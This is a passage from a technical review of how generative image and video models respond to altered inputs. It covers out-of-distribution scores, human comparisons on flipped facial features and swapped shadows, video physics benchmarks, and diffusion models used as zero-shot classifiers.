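The evidence is histograms and selected images, with no AUROCs, and a green sky is unusual in colour as well as in content. Since z is Gaussian, the score log p(z) depends only on the code's distance from zero, but nothing in GAN training requires ordinary pictures to have codes near zero. The second network was also trained only on generated images, so its low scores for digits could be extrapolation errors. The codes come from the GAN and involve no labels, but a separate network infers them from images, and the experiment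 can't fully separate its contribution from the GAN's.

### Reading uncertainty from a diffusion model

Recent detectors read information directly from the diffusion model being tested. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measure its uncertainty about what lies beneath the noise. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and their covariance describes how they differ. For a perfect denoiser D and noise of variance σ², this covariance can be calculated from how the output changes with the input:

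Cov(x | noisy x) = σ² × ∂D/∂(noisy x)

Each eigenvalue of the covariance is the amount of uncertainty along one independent direction. EigenScore takes the few largest eigenvalues at several noise levels, standardizes them using training images, and adds them up. It treats an image with a high total as unlike the training data. It estimates the eigenvalues by slightly changing the noisy image in different directions and comparing the model's outputs.

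The sum of all the eigenvalues equals, on average, the ordinary denoising error, which is used to calculate the likelihood bound. Shoushtari and colleagues compared denoising error with the largest eigenvalues on 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The average AUROC was 0.652 for denoising error, 0.834 for the three largest eigenvalues, and 0.840 for the largest alone. The useful information was therefore already in the denoising error, but thousands of other terms obscured it.

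Their headline average is higher, at 0.869, compared with 0.584 for the likelihood of a diffusion model. But they used validation data to choose the noise levels and averaging method for that result, which probably explains much of the difference from 0.834. For a CIFAR-100 model tested on faces, the AUROC was 0.700 in the main results and only 0.448 with the fixed settings.

Shoushtari and colleagues argue that denoising error should always be higher on foreign images. Their proof compares two denoisers on the same images, which doesn't establish how one denoiser's errors on two datasets compare. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, derive the missing term. For a perfect denoiser of the training distribution P, tested on another distribution Q,

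error on Q − error on P = (lowest possible error on Q − lowest possible error on P) + mismatch

Unlike the mismatch, the difference in brackets can be negative. The equation has the same form as the identity for likelihoods, with difficulty of denoising in place of entropy. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Javid and colleagues found that the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage that house numbers had from being easy to denoise.

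They also give an example in which the denoiser's uncertainty detects foreign data but its error does not. Suppose the training data lie on two parallel sheets, and the foreign data lie halfway between them. With heavy noise, a point could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser's output is near the middle. That output is nearly right for foreign points and wrong for genuine ones. But the denoiser's uncertainty is highest for points near the middle, so it still identifies the foreign ones.

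DUO combines denoising error with the sensitivity of features inside the network. It nudges a noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the activations of one intermediate layer respond, and sums the three largest eigenvalues of those responses. It chooses the layer without using outside images, by testing which one best distinguishes training images from their rotated and flipped copies. This favours layers that respond to the arrangement of a picture, since rotation preserves most of its texture.

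DUO's average AUROC on the same 12 pairings was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore in its default configuration, and it took 0.28 seconds per image instead of 9.48. With a CIFAR-10 model, DUO reached 0.986 on SVHN and 0.876 on CIFAR-100. For SVHN's house numbers, sensitivity rose as intended in the best intermediate layers but barely changed or fell at the network's output. Some information that distinguishes the datasets is therefore present inside the network but lost before it produces an image.

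Neither detector uses another encoder, so whatever separates the datasets comes from the tested model.

### Information held and information expressed

A model can contain semantic information that its pixel likelihood does not reflect. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that flows often generate images semantically similar to their training data, even though their likelihoods seem not to depend on meaning.

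The published results allow a check of whether a score depends on the training set. If a score ranked images the same way regardless of which dataset the model had learned, swapping the roles of the two datasets would turn an AUROC of A into 1 − A, and the two AUROCs would add up to 1. A higher sum means that the score depends on what the model learned from its dataset.

| Score | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 foreign | CIFAR-100 model, CIFAR-10 foreign | Sum |
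|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.517 | 0.492 | 1.01 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 0.558 | 0.480 | 1.04 |
| Glow, likelihood divided by that of a Glow trained on 80 million photographs | 0.668 | 0.528 | 1.20 |
| EigenScore | 0.884 | 0.652 | 1.54 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 1.53 |

The likelihoods rank these images almost as if the training set made no difference. Javid and colleagues used 500 test images from each dataset, so chance alone could explain a sum of 1.04. EigenScore and DUO use the same kind of diffusion model and clearly depend on the training set. These models therefore contain information about their training sets that their total likelihood hardly reflects.

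That information may not be semantic, because the two datasets also differ in texture. Neither EigenScore nor DUO has a control that changes the objects and keeps the textures.

A perturbation test can provide that control. The tester can calculate the paired difference separately for each noise level or each stage of a flow, so that a small response to meaning isn't lost in the total score. It also helps to score the same pairs with a second model of the same design, trained on unrelated photographs. Turning a mouth upside down changes the local edges for both models, but only the model trained on faces has had the chance to learn which way up a mouth should be.

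## Changing meaning while keeping low-level statistics fixed

The opposite of a contrast test rearranges pixels already in the image to make the picture wrong while keeping its colours, edges and complexity nearly the same. Fukiage used this design in a 2026 study of 25 generators and calls the alterations "content-preserving relational interventions", which keep the objects but break a relation between them.

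As calculated earlier, flipping part of an image in place can't raise a correct model's average likelihood. A second rule follows because flipping twice restores the original. Of an image x and its flipped version x′, the more probable one turns up more often in the data. A correct model therefore gives the unaltered image the higher likelihood in a share of pairs equal to

average of max(p(x), p(x′)) / [p(x) + p(x′)]

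which is at least one half. If the unaltered images win clearly less often than that, either the model or the score is wrong, or the test images don't come from the distribution the model learned.

### Upside-down eyes and mouths

Fukiage's face experiment uses the Thatcher illusion, which Peter Thompson described in 1980 with a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but people barely notice the change when the whole face is upside down.

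Fukiage took 140 public-domain portraits from FFHQ. A program located the eyes and mouth in each portrait, turned an elliptical patch around each feature upside down, and blended the patch's edge into the surrounding skin. Rotating both versions of each portrait by 180 degrees doubled the set to 280 pairs.

Sensitivity here means the average rise in a model's loss, in the standard-deviation units described earlier. The median across the 25 models was 2.24 for upright faces and 0.84 for upside-down ones. Human ratings, converted to the same scale, were 2.73 and 1.09.

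Seams around the patches can't easily explain this difference, since they are the same in both orientations. Maps of where the loss changed are also consistent with the model responding to the facial features. The loss rose mainly around the eyes and mouth in upright faces, and rose much less in the same places in upside-down faces.

Seams could still account for part of the rise in both orientations. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes a control that would measure this. For a test that shuffled square patches of an image, it copied only the thin boundaries between the shuffled patches onto the unshuffled image. The equivalent for faces would be to copy the blended ring around each flipped feature onto the original portrait without flipping the feature itself.

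A harder objection is that the model may know only what isolated eyes and mouths look like. In an upside-down face, a flipped eye is the right way up, so such a model would give flipped features a higher loss in upright faces and a lower one in upside-down faces. If the effects add, the two medians split into a part that doesn't depend on orientation, (2.24 + 0.84)/2 = 1.54, and a part that does, (2.24 − 0.84)/2 = 0.70. The first part includes any seam effect and any real mismatch between the features and the face. The second could come from familiarity with upright eyes or from knowledge of how upright faces fit together. The experiment doesn't separate these, so the second part would show knowledge about faces, but not necessarily about how their features relate.

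The portraits are also aligned, with the eyes always in about the same place. A Gaussian fitted to such portraits would also assign a lower likelihood to flipped eyes, because the wrong pixels would be dark. Alignment can't easily explain the results for models trained on general image collections. The three JiT models, for example, were trained only on ImageNet, which isn't a face dataset. Their agreement with human ratings rose with model size, reaching a correlation of 0.577 for the largest.

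### Exchanged shadows and reversed shading

The second experiment used computer-rendered scenes of simple objects above a floor. Fukiage altered them in three ways, with 96 pairs for each:

- **Shadows:** Two objects are placed symmetrically about the middle of the picture. Mirroring the floor from left to right gives each object the other's shadow.
- **Reflections:** The same operation on a shiny floor exchanges the reflections.
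- **Light direction:** Mirroring the central one of three objects makes its shading imply light from the opposite side.

The objects in the first two sets float slightly above the floor. If they touched it, swapping the shadows would also change the edges where object and floor meet, which might affect the loss.

The pairs vary in difficulty. Some swap the shadows of a teapot and a cow, while others swap the shadows of two identical objects facing different ways. People hardly notice the second kind of swap with a knotted ring, because its shadow looks much the same from either side, but they notice it with a teapot because the shadow of the spout points the wrong way. The error is also harder to notice in soft shadows than in sharp ones.

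### What the raters knew, and who was left out

People rated one image at a time on a five-point scale from "very unnatural" to "natural". The human effect for a pair is the average rating of the original minus that of the altered version, so it is a paired difference like the model's. After screening, the face experiment had 143 raters and an average of 35.8 ratings per image, and the scene experiment had 105 raters and an average of 26.2.

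Fukiage told raters what might be wrong with the images. Raters in the face experiment learned that the eyes and mouth could have been manipulated, and those in the shadow experiment judged whether each shadow matched its object. Fukiage did this so that people wouldn't overlook subtle faults or rate the images as photographs. The ratings therefore measure how strongly people respond to a fault they are looking for. Earlier psychophysical studies found that people often miss inconsistent lighting, so uninstructed viewers might have rated many altered scenes as natural. Fukiage reports no comparison with such viewers. The instructions don't affect the rise in the models' loss, but they might affect how well it correlates with human ratings.

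The screening removed anyone whose ratings agreed too little with everyone else's. It excluded 12% of raters in the face experiment but 36 of the 52 who judged light direction, which left 16 raters and only 12 ratings per image in that condition.

Fukiage checked whether excluding participants affected the results. Across the light-direction pairs, the human effects calculated from all 52 people had a correlation of 0.891 with those from the 16 who passed screening. The median correlation between models and people was 0.277 with screening and 0.255 without, so the exclusions had little effect on the comparison with the models.

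The evidence supports the description of human vision less well. The retained raters marked the altered images down by 0.996 points on average, and the excluded raters by 0.051. The average across all raters was about a third of a point. Most people in this condition either couldn't detect the reversed shading or weren't trying, and the data don't show which.

### How closely losses follow ratings

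The table gives correlations between changes in score and changes in human ratings across individual pairs. An encoder is a pretrained network that turns an image into features, and its score is the distance between the two images' features. Image-quality metrics estimate visible damage, with or without the original for comparison.

| Score | Faces | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 generators, median | 0.747 | 0.334 |
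| 25 generators, median, after removing differences between conditions | 0.411 | 0.271 |
| Best five generators, median | 0.816 | 0.602 |
| Best five encoders, median | 0.660 | 0.492 |
| Quality metrics using the original, median | 0.103 | 0.254 |
| Quality metrics without the original, median | 0.087 | 0.009 |

All 25 models had positive correlations in both experiments, the highest being 0.841 for faces and 0.639 for scenes.

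The first row overstates the agreement on faces. People and models both respond more to upright faces, and that alone produces a high correlation when the two orientations are pooled. The second row removes this effect by subtracting each condition's average, so it measures whether the model and the raters agree about, for example, which upright face looks worst. This reduces the correlation for faces by almost half but barely changes it for the best model on scenes, Wan2.1 14B, where it falls from 0.639 to 0.619.

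The quality metrics help test whether artifacts explain the ratings. One of them, NIQE, compares an image with the typical low-level statistics of undamaged photographs, so it is a rough substitute for the Gaussian baseline that Fukiage didn't fit. If the flips had visibly damaged the images and that damage had driven the ratings, such metrics should have tracked the ratings too.

Fukiage chose the layer of each encoder that best matched the human ratings, which favours the encoders. However, a feature distance is the same whichever image of the pair is the natural one, which puts the encoders at a disadvantage. Fukiage also correlated each kind of score with the ratings while holding the other constant. On faces, the correlation was 0.676 for the generators' losses and 0.130 for the encoders' distances. On scenes, the correlations were 0.510 and 0.375, so there the encoders' distances contained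 information about naturalness that the generators' losses lacked.

Newer models account for much of the agreement on scenes. An earlier version of the study, *A comparison of image naturalness perception between humans and image generative models* (Fukiage, 2025), tested only Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. Their correlations with ratings of altered lighting were 0.22 to 0.26, which Fukiage described as limited agreement. Both models still score about 0.23 on the 2026 scenes, but Qwen-Image reaches 0.576. Across all 25 models, the correlation between agreement on scenes and the logarithm of model size was 0.803.

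### Mismatches that people and models treat differently

Condition averages hide some of the most informative results. When two teapots exchanged shadows, the human effect was 1.46 standard deviations. It was 0.17 for two cows whose shadows had nearly mirror-image outlines, and about zero for the knotted rings. The best generators followed this pattern closely. The encoders and the metrics that use the original responded strongly to the knotted rings, since many pixels had changed. The rise in the generators' loss therefore depends on more than how much of the picture changed.

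Colour was another matter. Some pairs exchanged the reflections of two objects that differed only in hue:

| Objects and difference in hue | Human effect | Best five generators, median |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, a twentieth of the colour circle | 1.73 | 0.48 |
| Rings, a twentieth of the colour circle | 2.05 | 0.43 |
| Cubes, half of the colour circle | 2.25 | 2.48 |

People treated even a slight mismatch as plainly wrong. The models' loss rose roughly with the size of the mismatch, so they responded weakly to slight mismatches and as strongly as people to large ones. Swapping shadows between different shapes gave a similar result. People found all the swaps about equally unnatural (1.26 to 1.91), while the models' response ranged from 0.71 for a ring and a gear to 2.60 for a teapot and a cow.

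This pattern suggests that the models have learned that a shadow or reflection should resemble the thing above it, and that their loss rises gradually as the resemblance weakens. This resemblance is a relation between parts of a scene, so learning it is inconsistent with the strict low-level reading. But a model could learn it without representing a teapot as a kind of object, or representing that light travels in straight lines. Statistics of intermediate complexity, such as how outlines in one region tend to repeat in another, might be enough.

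The loss maps give some idea of how far the relation extends. After a shadow swap, the loss rose on the floor and also on the objects above it, whose pixels hadn't changed. After the central object was mirrored, the loss rose on the unchanged objects beside it. It isn't obvious that an artifact confined to the altered region would raise the loss elsewhere, but it could, because a denoising network combines information from the whole image.

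Larger models responded more strongly than smaller ones to exchanged reflections, but agreed no better with human ratings. Noisy ratings don't explain this, because the average ratings from two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.93 in that condition.

### Agreement peaks at noisier stages

Fukiage also calculated sensitivity and human agreement separately at each noise level. Agreement peaked at a higher noise level than sensitivity did in 20 of the 25 models for faces and in all 25 for scenes. The median gap between the two peaks was 14% of the denoising schedule for faces and 44% for scenes. The gap was largest for reflections, at 58%, and only 5% for shadows.

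Fukiage explains this by the order in which a model generates a picture: it settles the layout while much of the noise remains, and fine detail later. At low noise levels, an alteration can greatly raise the loss for reasons that people don't care about. This agrees with Premkumar's finding that class information enters at high noise levels and most of the bits enter at low ones. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, also found that the middle layers of video generators partly separate physically plausible videos from implausible ones even under heavy noise.

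Averaging over the whole noise schedule can thus understate what a model has learned about a relation. Choosing the noise level that best matches the ratings would overstate it, unless the tester chooses the level on one set of pairs and reports the result on another.

### Deleting a shadow and swapping two

Deleting a shadow and exchanging two shadows both make a scene physically wrong. Fukiage compared these edits in 96 rendered scenes. Deleting one shadow lowered the average loss of every model tested, but exchanging two raised the loss of the more capable models.

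The change in loss after a deletion has two parts:

change in loss = penalty for the missing shadow − saving from the plainer floor

A shadow has an outline and a gradual change of tone, which the network has to recover through the noise. An evenly lit floor has neither, and the network recovers it with less error. The negative total means that this decrease in error was larger than any increase caused by the missing shadow. The missing shadow may still have increased the error, so the result can't show that the models ignore missing shadows.

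Swapping two shadows keeps both in the picture, so the likelihood gained from a simpler image nearly cancels and the penalty for mismatched shadows becomes visible. A swap also can't raise a correct model's average likelihood, because a second swap undoes the first. Deletion irreversibly turns scenes with many different shadows into the same bare floor, which lowers the entropy of the images and might raise even a correct model's average likelihood.

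The same reasoning applies to other edits, such as removing a person's reflection from a mirror or one leg from a table, which make a picture simpler as well as wrong. Because simpler pictures tend to have lower loss, the tester learns very little if the loss falls, but a rise is stronger evidence that the model has learned the relation than its size suggests.

### Paired losses for impossible videos

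Several groups have tested video generators on physics by comparing a model's losses on paired videos. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) uses rendered videos of 12 scenarios, such as a falling ball, a waving cloth and a moving shadow. Each scenario has ten variations, and each variation has valid videos and versions that break one physical law. The test adds the same noise to both videos in a pair and counts an error if the valid one doesn't get the lower loss. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

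Average error rates for the 12 models ranged from 60.8% for AnimateDiff to 43.6% for HunyuanVideo, so even the best model was only slightly better than chance. Error rates on individual scenarios were far more extreme. Wan2.1 14B was wrong on 13.3% of pendulum pairs and 61.7% of sliding-block pairs, and six of the models were wrong on more than 80% of waving-cloth pairs.

Random guessing would give an error rate of about 50%, so a rate above 80% means the model consistently assigns a lower loss to the impossible video. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible interactions are visually simpler than valid ones. They kept the camera, lighting, textures and objects the same within each variation, and argue that any difference in loss must then come from the physics. But videos matched in these ways can still differ in complexity. Their invalid videos include some with erased shadows,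 which have the deletion problem again, and others with reversed flows or scrambled frames.

*GEOPHYS* (2026) provides evidence that the valid and invalid videos in LikePhys pairs differ in simple ways. It used several networks to measure how frame features change over time. One network, a model of the first stage of visual processing in the brain, separated valid from invalid videos with 77.6% accuracy. Its simple features respond to local edges and their motion, so a generator could do well or badly on many of the pairs without any grasp of physics.

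Playing a real video backwards comes closer to Fukiage's design because it keeps every frame. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,232 clips and 13 generators. The table shows how often the forward version had the lower loss under three of the models, and how often people correctly identified the reversed version.

| | Everyday events | Physics experiments | Human actions | Animals | Average |
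|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video 2B | 58.6% | 57.6% | 54.3% | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| Wan2.2 A14B | 36.8% | 77.3% | 66.2% | 36.5% | 54.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | 25.8% | 64.4% | 86.5% | 31.5% | 52.1% |
| People | 76.6% | 91.7% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 79.1% |

LTX-Video 2B had the highest average of any model. HunyuanVideo's average was near chance, but it strongly preferred forward videos of human actions and *reversed* videos of everyday events.

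Reversing a video twice restores it, so the rule about pairs applies, and a correct model should prefer the forward version at least half the time. With 500 clips of everyday events, chance alone would rarely take such a model below 45%, and HunyuanVideo's 25.8% is far below that. Xie and colleagues attribute low scores to models that have learned local smoothness but not the direction of time. That would explain a score of 50%, but not a strong preference for the wrong direction. Something in the clips or the score must favour reversed playback. One candidate is video compression, which usually predicts frames from earlier ones and could leave traces that depend on the direction of playback. The loss estimate is also rough, because it uses one draw of noise at each of ten noise levels, but this would add scatter rather than a consistent bias.

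To separate causality from the direction of time, Xie and colleagues had a vision-language model sort the clips by whether one event visibly causes another. Reversing a clip of a shattering vase breaks a causal relation, while reversing one of a car on a motorway mostly doesn't, so the forward version should win more often among the causal clips. For Wan2.1 14B, it won in 54.8% of the causal clips and 48.9% of the others, compared with 85.1% and 76.4% for people. The amount of motion was nearly the same in both groups of clips. With 1,232 clips, though, a gap of six points is at most about two standard errors, and LTX-Video 2B showed no gap.

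LikePhys and YoCausal both compared their model rankings with human judgments of videos the models had generated. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.44 for LikePhys and 0.67 for YoCausal. This agreement is less specific than Fukiage's. Models with better scores tend to generate more plausible videos, but larger and newer models would tend to do better on many measures. The correlation doesn't show that the loss identifies the particular videos people find wrong.

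### Crossing the alteration with its meaning

A paired test can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, demonstrated this with V-JEPA2, which predicts abstract features of future frames and doesn't generate images. They rendered a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap, and in each setting the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap.

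V-JEPA2's average prediction error was higher for stopping in both the gap and platform settings, so the error followed the movement whether or not it was possible. Testing only the gap would have suggested that the model had learned about support, and testing only the platform would have suggested the opposite.

The upside-down faces in Fukiage's experiment serve a similar purpose. For the shadow pairs, the swaps between knotted rings are only a partial equivalent. A full equivalent would render each scene twice, once with the correct shadows and once with the lights arranged so that the exchanged shadows are correct. If the loss still rose after the exchange in the second set, the models would be responding to the shadows' shapes and positions, not to whether they fit the scene.

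Averaging a model's error over a whole video or image can hide a failure in the part that matters. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marks where and when each of 150 impossible videos departs from its possible twin, and compares a V-JEPA model's error there with its error over the whole video. The two measures disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs. In 19 pairs, the model was right overall but wrong at the violation, so the correct answer came from an irrelevant part of the video. *Proprio* (2026), which uses a video generator's own loss to choose among its outputs, can restrict the score to moving regions for a related reason. For still images, the tester already knows which pixels changed and can report the paired difference separately for the altered region, the objects related to it, and the rest of the picture.

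## Testing the model as a classifier of altered images

A perturbation test can also keep the image fixed and vary the label. Many generative models are conditional, meaning they take a class label or text prompt y as input and assign an image x a probability p(x | y). To classify an image, a tester scores it under every label and picks the highest-scoring one. The tester then alters the image and checks whether the chosen label changes.

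### Why a shift shared by all labels cancels

Rearranging the form of Bayes' rule used earlier gives the probability of each label:

log p(y | x) = log p(x | y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The last term is the same for every label, and so is log p(y) if all labels are equally common. For two such labels,

log p(x | dog) − log p(x | cat) = log [p(dog | x) / p(cat | x)]

Comparing an image's likelihood under different labels cancels the thousands of bits that encode texture and smoothness under any label, and leaves only the small part that depends on the label. Suppose fading a photograph to 80% contrast raises its log-likelihood by 553 nats under every label. If "dog" was 20 nats ahead of "cat" before the change, it is still 20 nats ahead afterwards. A model can therefore assign higher likelihoods to faded photographs and still classify every one of them correctly.

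The cancellation fails when an alteration shifts the labels' scores by different amounts, which can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose two classes of image are Gaussian with the same mean in 3,072 dimensions, and class B has 10% less contrast than class A. For a typical image from A, the perfect model scores A 37 nats above B. When the image is faded to 80% contrast, the model scores B 93 nats above A, because low contrast is evidence for B. Nearly every faded image from A gets the wrong label, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model is faulty.

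With real networks, the cancellation can also fail because estimation errors differ between labels. This is more likely if each class has a separately trained network. Extreme fading shrinks the label-dependent part of the score until random error determines the label.

### The Fourier-filter test

Researchers first ran these tests on discriminative classifiers, which output p(y | x) directly and do not model the image. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, wanted to change an image's statistics but leave its objects recognisable. They split each image into waves of different frequencies and deleted some. One filter kept only the low frequencies, about 37% of the total for CIFAR-10. The other deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%, using the same random choices for every image.

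They trained networks on each of the three versions of CIFAR-10 and tested every network on all three. The table shows the percentage of errors for a 200-layer network.

| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested on low frequencies only | Tested with random frequencies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low frequencies only | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Random frequencies deleted | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
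| All three versions | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Jo and Bengio found that accuracy depended heavily on whether the test images had the same frequencies as the training images, and that using a 92-layer network made little difference. They concluded that such networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that a network with abstract concepts would keep its accuracy on the filtered images. But a network that combined an object's outline with its fine texture would also do worse without the texture. The network trained on originals still classified 77% of the low-frequency images correctly, compared with 10% by guessing, which means much of what it had learned still applied to them.

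The inference also assumes that people can recognize the filtered images as easily as the originals. Jo and Bengio supported this with sample pictures but did not measure human accuracy. They defined a good alteration as one that produces a substantial gap in accuracy, so the gaps they report are not typical of harmless alterations.

Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio attributed the improvement to superficial robustness to those particular filters. That may be right, but if a large gap and a small gap both support the same conclusion, the test can't refute it. Jo and Bengio also cautioned against comparing the networks with people, who have seen objects under far more varied conditions.

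### Diffusion models as classifiers

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) and *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) independently showed how to classify images with a text-to-image model without further training. In Clark and Jaini's version, each label becomes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". The program adds noise to the image, has the model remove it under each prompt, and measures the squared error of each result. It repeats this at many noise levels t between 0 and 1, weights the errors by exp(−7t), and chooses the prompt with the lowest average.

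Using the same noised image for every prompt reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100, and dropping implausible labels early reduced it by another factor of 8 to 10. Paired images should also share the same noise.

The weighting affects what the classifier responds to. The ordinary training loss weights the same errors by the signal-to-noise ratio, which becomes very large as the noise disappears. Clark and Jaini used exp(−7t), which gives much less influence to the lowest noise levels, where fine detail matters most. They chose it because it resembled a weighting they had fitted to CIFAR-100 labels.

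They compared two diffusion models with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Google's Imagen classified 96.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and CLIP 94.7%. On the SVHN house numbers, which likelihood tests often misjudge, Imagen reached 62.7% and CLIP 21.5%. On ImageNet, Imagen scored 62.7%. CLIP scored 63.4% on images shrunk to the same 64×64 pixels and 75.1% on larger ones.

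Stable Diffusion's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% to 34.6% when the photographs were shrunk to 64×64 pixels, and to 15.5% at 32×32. Clark and Jaini suggest this is because Stable Diffusion trained only on high-resolution images. The same drop would be evidence, by Jo and Bengio's reasoning, that the model had learned surface statistics.

### When shape and texture conflict

Some test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, counting only those that match either the shape or the texture. People have an average shape bias of 96%.

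Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, measured it for Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, an autoregressive text-to-image model. They also measured accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, including blurred and noisy photographs, silhouettes and sketches. The last column of the table shows error consistency, the degree to which a model and people make mistakes on the same images. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

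| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, a standard discriminative model | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

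The generative models stand out for their shape bias, but ViT-22B is well ahead of them in accuracy. CLIP's shape bias changes by 23 points with the number of prompts, so small choices in the procedure affect the results. All three generative models did much worse than people on rotated images, and they struggled to generate upside-down objects on request.

A known flaw of shape bias is that it ignores images for which the model chooses neither object, so a model can score highly by getting a few shapes right and labelling everything else at random. This did not happen in Clark and Jaini's tests, where Imagen correctly identified the shape in 84.4% of all conflict images, Stable Diffusion in 72.5%, ViT-22B in 68.7% and CLIP in 51.6%.

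Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion noise causes the shape bias, because noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines. When they trained a ResNet-50 on noised images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. Also noising the test images raised it to 78% but reduced accuracy on altered images from 57% to 43%. This ResNet is a discriminative model, so much of the bias can arise without generative training.

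Robustness in other tests also varies with the type of generative model. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports that a diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet recognised sketches better than nearly all the discriminative models in the comparison, while a flow classifier and an autoregressive classifier had no such advantage. The paper attributes the difference to denoising. However, diffusion classifiers do not withstand every alteration. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which gradually added snow or a cartoon style to images, a diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average, compared with 7 for a supervised vision transformer and 5 for one pretrained to fill in missing parts of images.

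### Blurring the input of an ordinary classifier

Imagen's base network shrinks every test image from 224×224 pixels to 64×64, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked whether this step alone could explain Imagen's human-like behaviour. They blurred or shrank the test images before giving them to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, without retraining the network.

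| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64×64 and enlarged again | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring the images brought OpenCLIP's shape bias level with people's and made its mistakes more human-like than Imagen's. Blur removes most of the texture and leaves the outline as the main clue, so it can increase shape bias even if the network has learned nothing more about shape.

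Wolff and colleagues attribute the rise in error consistency to the way people took the test. Each person saw an image for only 200 milliseconds, and in that time human vision misses roughly the same fine detail that the study's best blur removes. Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which matters because a classifier that is right far more often than people can't share many of their mistakes.

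But resizing can't fully explain the shape bias of generative models. Jaini and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 512×512 images and Parti 256×256 images, and both still had shape biases above 90%. Both models' image encoders might discard some texture, but nobody appears to have measured how much this contributes to their shape bias.

### Training the same network with different objectives

In all of these comparisons, the models differ in several ways that could affect the results. Imagen and CLIP differ in architecture, size, training images and text encoder as well as training objective, and Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that no single factor explains the results.

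Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, came closer to a fair comparison by training every model from scratch on the same data. In their Waterbirds test, the type of bird usually matches the background, and the score is the accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, such as those with a mismatched background. A diffusion classifier scored 79.4% and a standard ResNet-50 scored 32.2%. They argue that a discriminative model can stop learning once the background predicts the label, while a generative model must also account for the bird. The diffusion network had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 only 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better, so size is unlikely to explain the gap, but the architectures still differed.

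Their one exactly matched comparison used text from online comments. Generative training raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. They also showed with artificial Gaussian data that generative classifiers lose their advantage when the feature that defines the class is noisy.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, ran the matched comparison on images. They used joint energy-based models, in which one network produces both kinds of probability. For each label y the network outputs a number f_y(x), and

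p(y | x) = exp f_y(x) / Σₖ exp f_k(x)

p(x) = Σₖ exp f_k(x) / Z

Z is the normalizing constant, which is infeasible to compute but cancels in classification because it is the same for every label. The training objective is a weighted sum:

α × log p(x) + (1 − α) × log p(y | x)

The network is an ordinary classifier at α = 0, and its training is purely generative at α = 1. An extra scaling factor keeps the classification and generative parts comparable in strength. The group trained 11 networks with the same architecture, size and data, raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

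Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached nearly 70% in the best mixed models. The training objective therefore affects shape bias, and resizing can't explain this difference because every network received the same input. But 70% is well below Imagen's 99%, so scale, data and input processing may also contribute.

On all six benchmarks of similarity to people, however, including judgments of image similarity, glossiness and ambiguous photographs, a mixture of generative and discriminative training gave the closest match, with the best α ranging from 0.3 to 0.8. An earlier study had found a generative model closer to human judgments of glossiness than a discriminative one. But with the architecture held constant, the purely discriminative network came closer than the purely generative one, and an equal mixture came closer than either.

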